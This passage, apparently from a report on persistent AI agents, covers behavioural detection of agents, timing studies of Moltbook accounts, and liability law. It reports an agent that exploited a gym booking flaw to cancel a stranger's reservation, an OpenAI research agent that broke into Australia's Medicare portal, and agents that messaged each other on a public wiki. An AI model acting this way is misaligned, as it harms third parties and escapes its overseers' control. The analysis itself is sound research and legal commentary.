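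Two features of the test probably helped the classifier. All 30 people used the same laptop, which belonged to the researchers, so the technical data for human visitors described only one computer. Four of the agents also skipped the last page in every run, and the classifier's data included which pages each visitor reached. Skipping that page is a real difference in behaviour, but it may not appear on a site with a different layout.

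### Which model is behind the agent?

An agent's actions can even reveal which language model is choosing them. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the same agent framework and had them answer questions on Wikipedia and choose products on Amazon. A small program in each page recorded clicks, key presses, scrolling and the pauses between them. The researchers used 525 tasks for training and 263 for testing.

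The F1 score for the best-recognised model was 0.96 on one set of tasks. The average over all 14 models was between 0.73 and 0.79, depending on the tasks, while guessing would score about 0.07. The most useful clues were how long a model paused before acting and how much its pauses varied. The average F1 rose from 0.27 after ten recorded events to 0.72 after 100.

A site owner could use this to exclude one company's model, or to check whether an agent runs on the model its operator named. A malicious owner could use it to choose a prompt injection known to work on that model. The study assumed the visitor was already known to be an agent, so it doesn't show how to tell an agent from a scripted bot or a person.

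### Why laboratory accuracy is not field accuracy

Most of these tests used a closed set, in which every visitor belonged to a category the classifier had already learned. A live site also gets agents that nobody has studied. Lugoloobi and colleagues left one model out of the training and checked whether the classifier could flag it as unknown. The classifier usually did slightly better than chance, but for the best-recognised model it did worse than chance on three of the four sets of tasks.

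Scores also fell when the researchers changed something between training and testing.

| Study | Original test | Change | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, behaviour only | Same three tasks | A task absent from the training data | 0.9994 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Wang and colleagues, behaviour and browser | Same three tasks | A task absent from the training data | 1.00 | 0.93 to 0.97 |
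| Kang and colleagues | Whole visits | Only the first three requests | 1.00 | A little over 0.60 |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues, 14 models | Same set of tasks | A different website | 0.73 to 0.79 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues, six models | Same agent framework | A different agent framework | 0.80 to 0.83 | 0.10 to 0.21 |

Guessing among six models scores about 0.17, so the classifier performed close to chance after the framework changed. Training on both frameworks brought the score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. Rewording the shopping instruction given to four of the models also lowered the F1 from 0.92 to 0.44, and retraining raised it to 0.96. This sensitivity to wording is a particular problem with persistent agents, because each operator writes their own instructions and the agent may later edit them.

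A detector therefore needs regular retraining, which is easier for a company that handles traffic for many sites than for a single site owner. Fayolle and colleagues saw several tools change noticeably within four months. Kang and colleagues acknowledge they didn't test their classifier on later versions of the agents.

#### What a 1% false alarm rate means

Even a detector that keeps its accuracy can be wrong about most of the visitors it flags. Suppose a forum gets 100,000 visits a day and agents make 100 of them. Its detector catches 99% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

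correct alarms = 100 × 0.99 = 99

false alarms = 99,900 × 0.01 = 999

share of alarms that are correct = 99 / (99 + 999) = 9%

If agents make 0.1% of visits, a detector that is right 99% of the time will be wrong about roughly ten of every eleven visits it flags. If they make 1% of visits, half the flags are correct, and at 10% about 92% are. The real share varies between sites and is hard to measure without a detector that already works. Fayolle and colleagues also left their test sites open to the public for about three months, without sending any visits themselves, and found no clear match for any of the agents they had studied.

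For nine out of ten alarms to be correct on the example forum, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.011%, or one in 9,000 visits. None of the studies included enough people to measure a rate that low. Wang and colleagues' best classifier made no mistakes on its test data, but that data included only about 109 human sessions, so the actual false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 2.7%. For the 30 people in Kang and colleagues' study, the equivalent limit is about 10%. Showing a rate of one in 9,000 would take roughly 27,000 human sessions without a false alarm.

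False alarms would affect some people more than others. People on phones have no pointer to move, password managers fill in forms instantly, and some disabled people use software that clicks or types for them. Checking the same visitor twice wouldn't help much, because the same behavior would probably cause a second false alarm.

How much a false flag matters depends on what the site does next. An extra puzzle takes a wrongly flagged person a few seconds. On the example forum, automatically suspending every flagged account could lock out hundreds of people a day to stop 99 agent visits. It makes more sense to use the detector to choose which visits to check more closely, or to limit what a suspicious visitor can do until someone has checked.

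### When there is no browser

All the page-based methods depend on the visitor opening a page in a browser, which many agents don't need to do. MJ Rathbun could do everything through GitHub's command-line tool, and an agent with access to a service's programming interface, which lets programs exchange data with the service directly, never loads a page. Without a page, there is no pointer, screen size or scrolling to measure. A scripted bot would use the same interface in the same way.

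Some agents switch between a browser and plain requests. In Fayolle and colleagues' tests, OpenClaw sometimes fetched a page with a Python tool instead of its browser, and its connection then looked the same as some of those from cURL, the simple scraper. General chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini also typically fetched pages with plain requests, so the researchers left them out of the main comparison. Such requests are easy to recognise as automated, but the connection alone doesn't show whether a fixed script or a language model made them.

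Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, propose a test for services that want to admit agents but keep out scripts, which can flood a service with junk at almost no cost. The service generates a short report from a private template, fills in names and numbers at random, and asks a question about it. Answering requires understanding the text, which is hard for a simple rule-based program. Eight language models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, using an average of 1,647 tokens per question, which costs less than one cent at Haiku's prices.

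This reverses the idea of a CAPTCHA, and it works without a browser. But a correct answer shows only that a language model took part in that exchange. An otherwise fixed script could call a model just for the question, and a person could paste the question into a chatbot. Like proof-of-work, the test makes junk harder to send, but it doesn't establish what kind of visitor is there.

Xu and Li also tried to tell agents, scripted bots and people apart by watching them in a browser. They recorded 720 visits to a shopping site by 12 people, six scripted-bot set-ups and three agent set-ups. Their four classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy on tasks they hadn't trained on. This test was more demanding than most of the others, but it covered few people and few agent set-ups.

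When requests come through a programming interface, a service has to rely mostly on what it knows about the account behind them, such as who registered it, what it sends, how much and when. Large volumes still stand out, and a service can cap every account's requests or posts without knowing what is behind it. Timing can also be revealing, as it was with MJ Rathbun's 59 hours of regular activity, but it is more useful for detecting software than for identifying which kind.

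## Can activity records show whether a person is steering the agent?

When a scripted bot posts an insult, its author wrote either the insult or the rule that produced it, so investigators know the idea came from a person even if they never find out who. An agent's insult may have come from the model, responding to something it read on its last wake, or from an operator who typed "write something nasty about him" a minute earlier. The post can look the same either way, and an activity record like MJ Rathbun's may not show which happened.

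An action is automated if software carries it out, and steered if a person told the agent to take that particular action. Actions are often both, because an operator's order still passes through the model and the framework. Showing that software wrote a post therefore does not show that the agent acted alone.

### A forum where the agents may be people

Most of the research on this question concerns Moltbook, a discussion site laid out like Reddit that opened to AI agents on January 28, 2026. An owner registers an agent, usually one running on OpenClaw, and confirms the link with a post on X. The agent visits the site on its heartbeat to read, post and comment, while people are only supposed to watch. In the first days, accounts discussed whether they were conscious, founded a mock religion about crustaceans, called Crustafarianism, and published manifestos against humanity. People quickly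 shared screenshots as evidence that AI systems had begun to organise themselves.

The security company Wiz then found that anyone on the internet could read and change the site's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the 1.5 million agents the site claimed belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 each. A short program could register agents without limit, and a person could publish as an "agent" by sending the site a simple web request. The database also contained the keys to every account, so an outsider could have posted under any agent's name. Wiz concluded that Moltbook was "largely humans operating fleets of bots", a line that Fortune (2026) repeated.

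The ownership figures are weaker evidence of steering than that line suggests. Someone with 88 agents has less time to direct each one than someone with a single agent, and most of the accounts had not posted. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 20,894 of about 1.6 million registered agents had done so by February 2.

The security hole means nobody can be sure an agent wrote any given post from those days. Wiz helped close it by February 1, but some doubt about who was posting remained. In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, Cha and Kim (2026) studied 202,213 posts from 3,479 accounts in April and May and could not verify that every account was non-human.

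### Measuring how evenly an account posts

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to work out from public timestamps which accounts had a person directing them. Li started with the heartbeat, the agents' regular check of the site, which Li says Moltbook's instructions set at every four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, while a person who prompts it at irregular times will make those intervals uneven.

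Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / mean gap

The standard deviation measures how far the gaps typically lie from their mean. It is the square root of the average squared distance from that mean. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean makes an account that posts hourly comparable with one that posts daily.

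Suppose an account leaves gaps of 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.2 and 3.8 hours. The mean is 4.0 hours:

standard deviation = √((0 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04) / 5) = 0.14 hours

coefficient of variation = 0.14 / 4.0 = about 0.04

Another account leaves gaps of 0.2, 9, 0.5, 14 and 1.3 hours, with a mean of 5.0 hours:

standard deviation = √((23.04 + 16 + 20.25 + 81 + 13.69) / 5) = 5.55 hours

coefficient of variation = 5.55 / 5.0 = about 1.1

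An account that posts at perfectly even intervals scores 0. An account that is equally likely to post at any moment, regardless of when it last posted, scores about 1 over a long period. Higher scores mean that the posts come in bunches with long pauses between them.

Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 accounts over 14 days. The calculation used only posts, since an agent may comment at any time in reply to someone else. It also required at least five posts per account, which left 9,838 accounts. The other 82% posted too little to classify.

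| Coefficient of variation | Accounts | Share of classified accounts | Li's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 584 | 5.9% | Autonomous |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 926 | 9.4% | Autonomous |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 2,941 | 29.9% | Unclear |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | 3,722 | 37.8% | Human-influenced |
| Above 2.0 | 1,665 | 16.9% | Human-influenced |

Li therefore classed 15.3% of these accounts as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced.

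Li also looked for the first account to raise each of six topics that had drawn attention to the site, including consciousness, Crustafarianism and the manifestos. Li found that none of the six started with a regular account and concluded that the viral stories were overwhelmingly the work of people. But Li had enough timing data to classify the first poster for only four topics. Three were irregular and one was in the unclear range. Since only 15.3% of classified accounts were regular, four picked at random would include no regular ones about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

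Li also argued that these topics became less common after the site shut down and restarted in early February, as if people had to keep pushing them. The manifestos' share of posts fell to about a seventh of its earlier level. But the phrase "my human", which Moltbook's own instructions had suggested to agents, also fell to about a quarter of its earlier level, a steeper drop than for consciousness or Crustafarianism. A decline therefore does not show that a topic came from an operator, since topics also go out of fashion on their own.

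### The shutdown as a test

Li had no list of accounts known to be steered, so the timing classes needed an outside check. Li tried two, and neither matched the timing classes. The first looked for signs of human involvement in the posts themselves, such as advertising, reports of a completed task or exaggerated talk about being an AI. The second used the owner's X account, including its number of followers and whether its name looked automatically generated. Cramér's V, which measures association from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match, was 0.04 for both.

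Li takes this to mean that timing, content and ownership capture separate aspects of human involvement. That is possible, since an operator can tell an agent to post advertisements at regular intervals. But the same result would also be expected if the timing classes had little to do with human involvement.

That left the shutdown as the main evidence. The security problem forced Moltbook offline for 44 hours, according to Li, and the restart reset the keys that agents used to sign in. Li treated this as a natural experiment, an outside event that affects two groups differently without a researcher arranging it. Owners who were actively directing their agents would notice the problem and reconnect them quickly, while agents left alone would stay disconnected until their owners happened to look. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted were irregular, compared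 with 36.9% overall.

The shutdown itself may have produced much of this difference. An account that posted before the shutdown and soon after the restart has a gap of about two days in its record. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours for ten days, apart from one gap of 44 hours. Its coefficient is 1.1, so it counts as human-influenced even though nobody steered it. Li describes removing gaps shorter than one second but no correction for the shutdown. If the long gap stayed in the data, many early returners would have looked irregular whoever was running them.

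Li also gives two conflicting accounts of the restart. In one, every agent needed its owner to reconnect it, so the steered accounts came back first. In the other, agents on a heartbeat needed no reconnecting and came back before people did. Li uses the second account to explain why the share of regular accounts rose to 47.9% between February 3 and 6. If either order supports the method, the shutdown can't test it.

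Even the dates are uncertain. The start and end times in Li's methods section are 68 hours apart, not 44. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, a study of a separate collection of Moltbook posts, found an account still active at 00:51 UTC on February 2, when the site was supposedly offline. Li collected the data and finished the paper in under three weeks, relied heavily on AI tools and warned that errors might remain.

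### Irregular accounts can be automated

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments collected over 40 days. Of the 100 most active accounts still running at the end, 99 were irregular, with coefficients well above 0.7. Yet no person could have operated these accounts by hand. The busiest took 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, and about a quarter of the gaps across all 100 accounts were shorter than one second. The coefficients were high because the accounts worked in rapid bursts separated by long pauses.

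Zerhoudi and colleagues' result doesn't directly contradict Li's classes, because they counted posts and comments together while Li left out comments. But it shows that an account's activity can be very irregular even when the account is fully automated.

Lewis, a philosopher, argues that regular posting can prove automation, while irregular posting is only weak evidence that a person is steering the agent. An agent may post off schedule because another account mentioned it, a webhook woke it, or the site made it wait and try again. Its owner may have closed the laptop it runs on or run out of tokens. The agent may also check the site on time and find nothing to post about.

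Simple examples show how much these things matter.

| Example | Coefficient of variation | Li's class | Is a person steering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator has ordered the same advertisement every four hours | 0 | Autonomous | Yes |
| An agent checks every four hours and posts at a random half of its checks | 0.71 | Unclear | No |
| An agent posts every half hour, but its owner closes the laptop from 8 p.m. to 8 a.m. | 2.3 | Human-influenced | No |
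| A person orders a post whenever they have time, with the uneven gaps in the worked case | 1.1 | Human-influenced | Yes |

In general, if an agent checks at fixed intervals and posts at a random share *p* of its checks, as in the second example, its coefficient is √(1 − *p*). The coefficient falls below 0.5 only if the agent posts at more than three quarters of its checks. An agent that posts only when it has something to say would therefore rarely count as autonomous under Li's method, even if it never missed a check.

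The length of the heartbeat is also in doubt. Li says agents check Moltbook at least four hours apart, while Zerhoudi and colleagues quote an instruction to check every 30 minutes. The site changed its instructions several times, which may explain the difference. The regular accounts in Li's study posted a median of 11.3 times a day, or about once every two hours, which is too often for a four-hour cycle with one post per check.

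### What timing can prove

Some timing patterns are very hard to explain without software. In Lewis's study, the account void_watcher received comments from three other accounts and, about three minutes later, published a different, relevant reply to each of them, all within 1.1 seconds. Nobody could have typed those replies that fast, or written them before the comments existed. Another account, eudaemon_0, published 6,224 comments in eleven calendar days, nearly half of them less than five seconds after the previous one.

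Signatures like these rule out a person typing each reply. Lewis says they also rule out a human puppeteer, but an operator could have told the agent to answer everyone who commented and to take a particular position, and the replies would have appeared just as quickly.

Timing can also link accounts to one another. Li found that four accounts had written 32.4% of the comments collected in the first part of the study, and that they posted almost all of theirs on February 5. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Software almost certainly sent those comments. It's hard to believe that four independent agents happened to begin the same campaign on the same day, so one person or group most likely planned it. Li first attributes the accounts to a single controller, but also allows for several operators because the comments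 were more varied than usual.

These accounts were both automated and steered. A test that sorts accounts into "human" and "autonomous" has no good place for them.

### Influence without an order

An operator can shape what an agent posts without asking it to post. Luo and colleagues matched 10,659 Moltbook agents with their owners' X accounts and compared them on 43 measures, including topics, mood and sentence length. On 37 of the measures, agents tended to resemble their own owners. The resemblance was weak, with the strongest correlation at 0.17 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

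Agents would also resemble their owners if the owners secretly wrote the posts, so Luo and colleagues looked at timing. When they excluded agents with a coefficient above 1.0, 32 of the 37 resemblances remained statistically significant. They then split the agents for which they could calculate a coefficient into two halves by regularity. The more regular half resembled their owners on 26 measures and the less regular half on 32. The resemblance also persisted among agents whose owners had written no public description for them.

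Luo and colleagues think much of this comes from everyday use. An agent that also handles its owner's files and email builds up notes about that person, which can shape what it posts. More than a third of the agents had published personal information about their owners, such as details of their work, health or finances, and few owners are likely to have told them to do so.

According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, agents on Moltbook regularly downloaded a checklist from the site's server and followed it step by step. When the site redesigned the checklist in early March, the number of posts per day halved. An agent may therefore be following the site's instructions even when its owner has given it none.

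### Which records would settle it?

Writing style is another public clue, but it mostly shows which account wrote a post. In *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026), a program that had learned the styles of 50 Moltbook accounts matched posts to the right account 89.6% of the time, compared with 45.8% for Reddit users. A sudden change of style might show that a person had started writing an account's posts. Style would not reveal an operator who gives the agent orders, because the model still writes the posts. Cha and Kim add that one system may run several accounts with different personas.

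Researchers with access to an agent's internal records can see much more. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied the Bau Lab's OpenClaw agents for two weeks while twenty researchers talked to them and tried to make them misbehave. Most of the agents' actions began with a person. The scheduled jobs often failed to start, so someone would message an agent to "check email" or trigger its heartbeat by hand. Such a run would look steered to an outsider because it was off schedule, although the person hadn't told the agent what to write.

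The researchers could tell the difference because they had the messages and the agents' files. Their finding that people started most actions probably doesn't apply to Moltbook, since the experiment was designed around people interacting with the agents.

For a particular post, the useful records are these:

| Record | Who normally has it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| What started the run: a timer, a message or another event | The operator, in the framework's run history | Whether a person woke the agent |
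| Messages between operator and agent | The operator and often the chat service | What the person asked for, and when |
| Instructions, memory files and scheduled jobs, with dated copies | The operator | Whether a standing order led to the post |
| The full text the model received | The operator, and possibly the model provider | What the model was responding to when it wrote the post |
| The web request that published the post | The site | Whether it came from the agent's usual machine |

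No single record is enough to show whether a person is steering the agent. A run history might show that a timer started the run at 3 a.m., while an earlier copy of the job shows that the operator rewrote its instructions at midnight. A person with the account's key can also post without using the agent, so the request log matters too.

Most of these records are on the operator's machine, and many are plain text files that the operator can edit or delete. Copies held by the model provider, the chat service or the site are more trustworthy, but they may be incomplete, especially if the operator switches between providers, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. The agent's own explanation can't replace the logs, since it can only draw on the same editable notes.

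Even complete records may leave room for disagreement about how much a message mattered. If the operator wrote "respond how you want" just before an agent published an attack, the logs would show that a person had prompted the agent but had not asked for an attack. If the provider still offered the same version of the model, an investigator could give it the same text many times, with and without the operator's message, to estimate how likely a similar attack was in each case.

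## Who answers for what an unattended agent does?

Logs can show what an operator typed and what the agent did next, but they don't settle who should pay for any harm or face a charge. A scripted bot's rules usually show what its author meant it to do, and they help explain accidents. If the earthquake bot posts a test record, a court could see that its rules have no exception for tests and ask whether a careful programmer would have added one. Finding the person responsible for a scripted bot is often the harder problem.

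When an agent causes harm, the operator, the framework's developers and the model provider may all truthfully say they didn't order the harmful step. The agent can't answer for it either, because it isn't a legal person and owns nothing. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist at York University, told The Indian Express that companies practise "responsibility laundering", in which responsibility spreads across developers, deployers and users until nobody seems responsible enough.

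### A place on a gym waiting list

In August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported on a man identified only as Andrew, who had asked his OpenClaw agent, which ran on Claude, to book his morning gym classes. Minutes later, the agent told him it had found a way to book classes several weeks ahead, far beyond the gym's limit. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top.

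Schneier (2026) quotes the reply in *AI Genie in the Wild*. The agent had found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and had tested this by cancelling the place of the person at the top of the list, which moved Andrew from fourth to third. Andrew asked it to put the person back, but it couldn't. He then had it write to the software's supplier about the flaw, according to *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* in Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine.

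The story depends on the account of Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, and many readers doubted it for that reason. Neither Anthropic nor the developer of the booking software responded to requests for comment, according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security agency, took the report seriously enough to publish advice about it the next day.

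If the account is accurate, five parties could have some responsibility.

| Party | What it knew | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew, the operator | The goal and, after the first booking, that the agent had got round a limit | Required approval before the agent changed anything, or stopped after the first warning |
| OpenClaw's developers | That agents with broad access sometimes overstep, but nothing about this run | Made approval the default for actions that affect other people |
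| Anthropic, the model provider | It received the text of each step, though probably no employee read it | Trained the model to refuse, or blocked the request automatically |
| The host, if Andrew rented a machine | At most, which addresses the machine connected to | Very little before the event |
| The booking software's supplier | How its own system handled cancellations | Checked that each cancellation came from the member who had made the booking |

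The supplier had the easiest and most reliable fix, since one check would have stopped agents, scripts and people alike. But the missing check doesn't make the access lawful or relieve everyone else of responsibility.

Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, told Information Age that any framework could have done the same and that the best companies' latest models usually reject such behaviour. That puts the responsibility mostly on the model. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of information technology, also blamed the framework for giving a model tools and access without strong limits. Both are partly right, because a model can refuse a step it recognises as wrong, but a framework can require approval for every cancellation, whether or not the model detects a problem.

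Anthropic had some power over this kind of use. The Indian Express's *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system* reports that in April the company stopped letting subscribers connect directly to frameworks such as OpenClaw. Andrew probably paid for access another way. Providers' terms generally make customers responsible for what they do with a model, but the person who lost the place never agreed to those terms.

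### When is an operator careless?

The most natural claim against an operator is negligence. In common-law countries, the injured person generally has to show that the operator owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of loss that a reasonable person could have foreseen.

American judges sometimes weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand wrote the comparison as a formula. Skipping a precaution is careless if:

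cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose reviewing one action takes 50 cents of an operator's time. If one unreviewed class booking in 1,000 costs a stranger $50, the expected harm is 5 cents per booking, and letting the agent book alone is reasonable. If one unreviewed article about a named person in 1,000 does $20,000 of damage, the expected harm is $20 per article, and publishing without review is careless. But reviewers miss some harm. In Anthropic's test, people refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, reviewing an article would prevent $2.72 of expected harm, which is still more than the 50 cents it costs.

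These numbers are invented, but they show why Andrew's second request is harder to defend than his first. Once the agent had said that it could get past the gym's limit, he had reason to expect similar behavior. If the chance of harm had risen to one in ten, the expected loss would have been $5, ten times the cost of looking.

Official advice also affects what counts as reasonable. After the gym case, the Australian Signals Directorate advised individuals to give agents only low-risk tasks and to review and approve their actions, especially when those actions involve other people or outside services. An operator who ignores that advice in 2027 will find it harder to argue that the result was unforeseeable. But few people would sue over a lost place in a gym class, so negligence law would rarely affect small harms like this one.

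### California's AB 316

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rule comes from Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, and is now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code.

The section doesn't remove other defences, so a defendant can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and whether someone else was at fault. It also doesn't make anyone automatically liable, so the plaintiff still has to prove negligence or another ground for the claim.

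If the gym case had happened in California, the law would have barred Andrew from arguing that he wasn't responsible because the agent cancelled the reservation. He could still have argued that nobody would expect a request about a waiting list to end with a stranger losing their place. In practice these arguments are close, since unforeseeable behaviour is much of what people mean when they call an agent autonomous. Courts will have to stop defendants from using the second argument to make the first. Each publicised incident makes that easier, because it weakens the claim that nobody could have known.

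The words "developed, modified, or used" cover operators, model providers and probably framework authors. A company that only rents out a server has arguably done none of those things. Neither, arguably, has the booking software's supplier, but Andrew could have pointed to the check missing from that software to reduce his own share of the blame. AB 316 applies only to civil claims, not criminal charges.

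### Is the agent like an employee or a trustee?

A careful operator is not liable in negligence, but might still be liable under agency law. Under agency law, a principal, meaning a person who authorises someone else to act for them, is bound by what that agent does within the authority given. Employers are also generally liable for harm their employees do in the course of their work, even if they chose and supervised those employees carefully.

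Winston Ma, who teaches at New York University's law school, argues in Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* (2026) that OpenClaw closely fits the traditional idea of agency. The user delegates a goal, the software chooses the method, and the consequences fall on the user. An employee who breaks a rule to get the boss a better deal is usually still acting within the scope of the job. By this analogy, Andrew would probably have to answer for the cancellation even if he had taken every reasonable precaution, because the agent did it to get what he had asked for.

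The main objection is that agency is a relationship between people, and software can't agree to act for anyone. American law has traditionally treated a program as a tool of whoever uses it. Whether the software counts as an agent or a tool hardly matters for contracts, since an operator whose software orders 500 brackets will normally have to pay for them either way. It matters for accidents that harm strangers, because people don't automatically have to pay for all the harm their tools cause.

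Ma goes further and compares a persistent agent to a trustee, someone who manages property on another person's behalf. A trustee has standing authority to act without waiting for instructions, much as an agent with a heartbeat wakes and acts by itself. A trustee also uses judgement, owes loyalty to the person who benefits, and is accountable to people who may never have authorised the arrangement.

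Ma concedes that the comparison between an agent and a trustee fails when something goes wrong. An agent can't be sued or own property. A court will enforce a trustee's duties, but an agent has only a system prompt, and in a persistent agent some of that text sits in files the agent can edit. A trustee who misuses someone's money has to make up the loss, whereas an agent has no money, so the operator would have to pay.

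Loyalty is also the wrong duty for many of these cases. The gym agent was entirely loyal to Andrew, and the person it harmed was a stranger. A trustee owes loyalty to the beneficiary, so treating the agent like a trustee would not help the stranger.

The trustee idea works better if the operator is the trustee. Someone who uses an agent to pay an elderly parent's bills or manage a club's funds already owes duties to the parent or the club's members. Handing the work to software doesn't remove those duties, and leaving the software unattended may breach them. Trustees must keep accounts that beneficiaries can inspect, which is a good model for an agent's logs.

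### Defective software in the European Union

Under the European Union's new product liability rules, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The maker is liable even without a contract with the injured person, as heise online's *Software providers beware* points out. The directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

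According to the EU directive's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles), software counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A model provider therefore can't avoid liability by arguing that it sells a service.

Free and open-source software is exempt if people develop and supply it outside commercial activity. That probably protects volunteers who contribute to a framework, although heise online reports that the limits of the exemption are still in dispute. It doesn't protect a company that builds the same code into something it sells, according to the legal site Cyber Laws. The maker of a device with OpenClaw preinstalled would therefore be responsible for the whole product, including the parts it got for free.

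The directive covers a much narrower range of damage: death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner doesn't use professionally. It would apply to an agent that deletes somebody's family photographs while tidying a disk, but not to one that loses somebody's place on a waiting list. An insulting article, such as the one MJ Rathbun published about Scott Shambaugh, would count only if it made the person ill. Only individuals can claim, so a government department couldn't claim for a hacked website.

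The claimant has to show that the software was defective. The European Parliament's summary defines a defective product as one that fails to provide the safety a person is entitled to expect, taking into account the foreseeable effects of other products used with it. Model providers know that customers connect their models to tools, so they can hardly call this use unforeseeable. But every language model makes mistakes, and courts will have to decide how often a model can make one, such as deleting the wrong folder, before it counts as defective.

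### The Medicare statistics portal

By contrast, OpenAI both developed the model and ran the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics service, so there was no hobbyist to blame. It was an internal research agent, not a persistent assistant like OpenClaw, but nobody was directing its individual steps.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Around 4 or 5 a.m. Canberra time on June 19 (June 18 in the United States), it turned to the Medicare portal.

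According to OpenAI's later email to the government, the agent used the public reporting page to make the server carry out its instructions, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Early reports mentioned three other government websites, but Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent's visits to those appeared normal and involved only public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

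#### Intent and computer-misuse law

Under Australia's Criminal Code, unauthorised access to restricted data carries up to two years in prison, and unauthorised modification that impairs data carries up to ten, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System*. For either offence, prosecutors must prove that the person knew the access or change was unauthorised.

For a scripted bot, the code often supplies that proof. A program that tries 10,000 stolen passwords on a login page has no innocent explanation. But Andrew asked about a waiting list, and OpenAI asked for research on medical spending. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, calls agents "a poor fit" for these offences. An agent can't hold knowledge or intent in law, so the prosecutor must prove that the person or company behind it did, even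 when they neither directed nor foresaw the act. Hattie expects that to be very difficult.

However, the person running an agent may learn later that its actions were unauthorised. After Andrew's agent described the flaw, he knew that the cancellation was unauthorised. If he had then told it to remove the next two people as well, the computer-misuse offences would have fitted his conduct much better. Similarly, if a company discovers its agents breaking into websites and keeps running them unchanged, it can less plausibly claim ignorance each time it happens.

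American law raises the same difficulty. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) asks whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, exposes a company to liability when its agent breaks into a system without being told to. It discusses incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models entered other organisations' systems during tests. The Act's central offence requires intentional access without authorisation, so a prosecutor would have to show that a person intended the access.

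By November, the Australian Federal Police had received no formal report of a crime in the Medicare case and had not opened a criminal investigation. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that a government review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit this offence if an AI model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

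This would avoid the problem of intent, since prosecutors could examine what the company did about containment, monitoring and access without having to prove what anyone knew. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. The objection is that "reasonable steps" is vague for a technology whose makers are still learning how to control it, so a company might be prosecuted for a failure that nobody knew how to avoid. That defence would probably not have helped OpenAI much here. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said the solution could be as simple as disconnecting the agent's computer from the internet, though it is hard to research public spending offline. Limiting the agent to ordinary page requests on an approved list of sites would have left it more useful.

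#### Who has to report an incident?

OpenAI had recorded the intrusion internally by August 12, after reviewing billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10. The agency's staff didn't read the message for almost 36 hours because it had gone to an inbox they checked once a day. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

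| Stage | Length |
|---|---|
| From the intrusion to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to the email | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days |

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australian government systems had failed to detect the breach, and that the investigation would also look at why. OpenAI has not always disclosed such events itself. In September 2026, outside researchers revealed that its agents had been leaving messages for one another on a public wiki, as Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*.

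Existing reporting laws apply to large developers. California's SB 53 gives companies that train the most computationally demanding models 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident. With a 15-day limit, the Medicare email would have been sent about two weeks earlier. But the law defines a critical incident mostly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it might not have covered an incident involving a statistics portal. Australia's planned rules would require AI companies to notify the government of cybersecurity incidents "rapidly".

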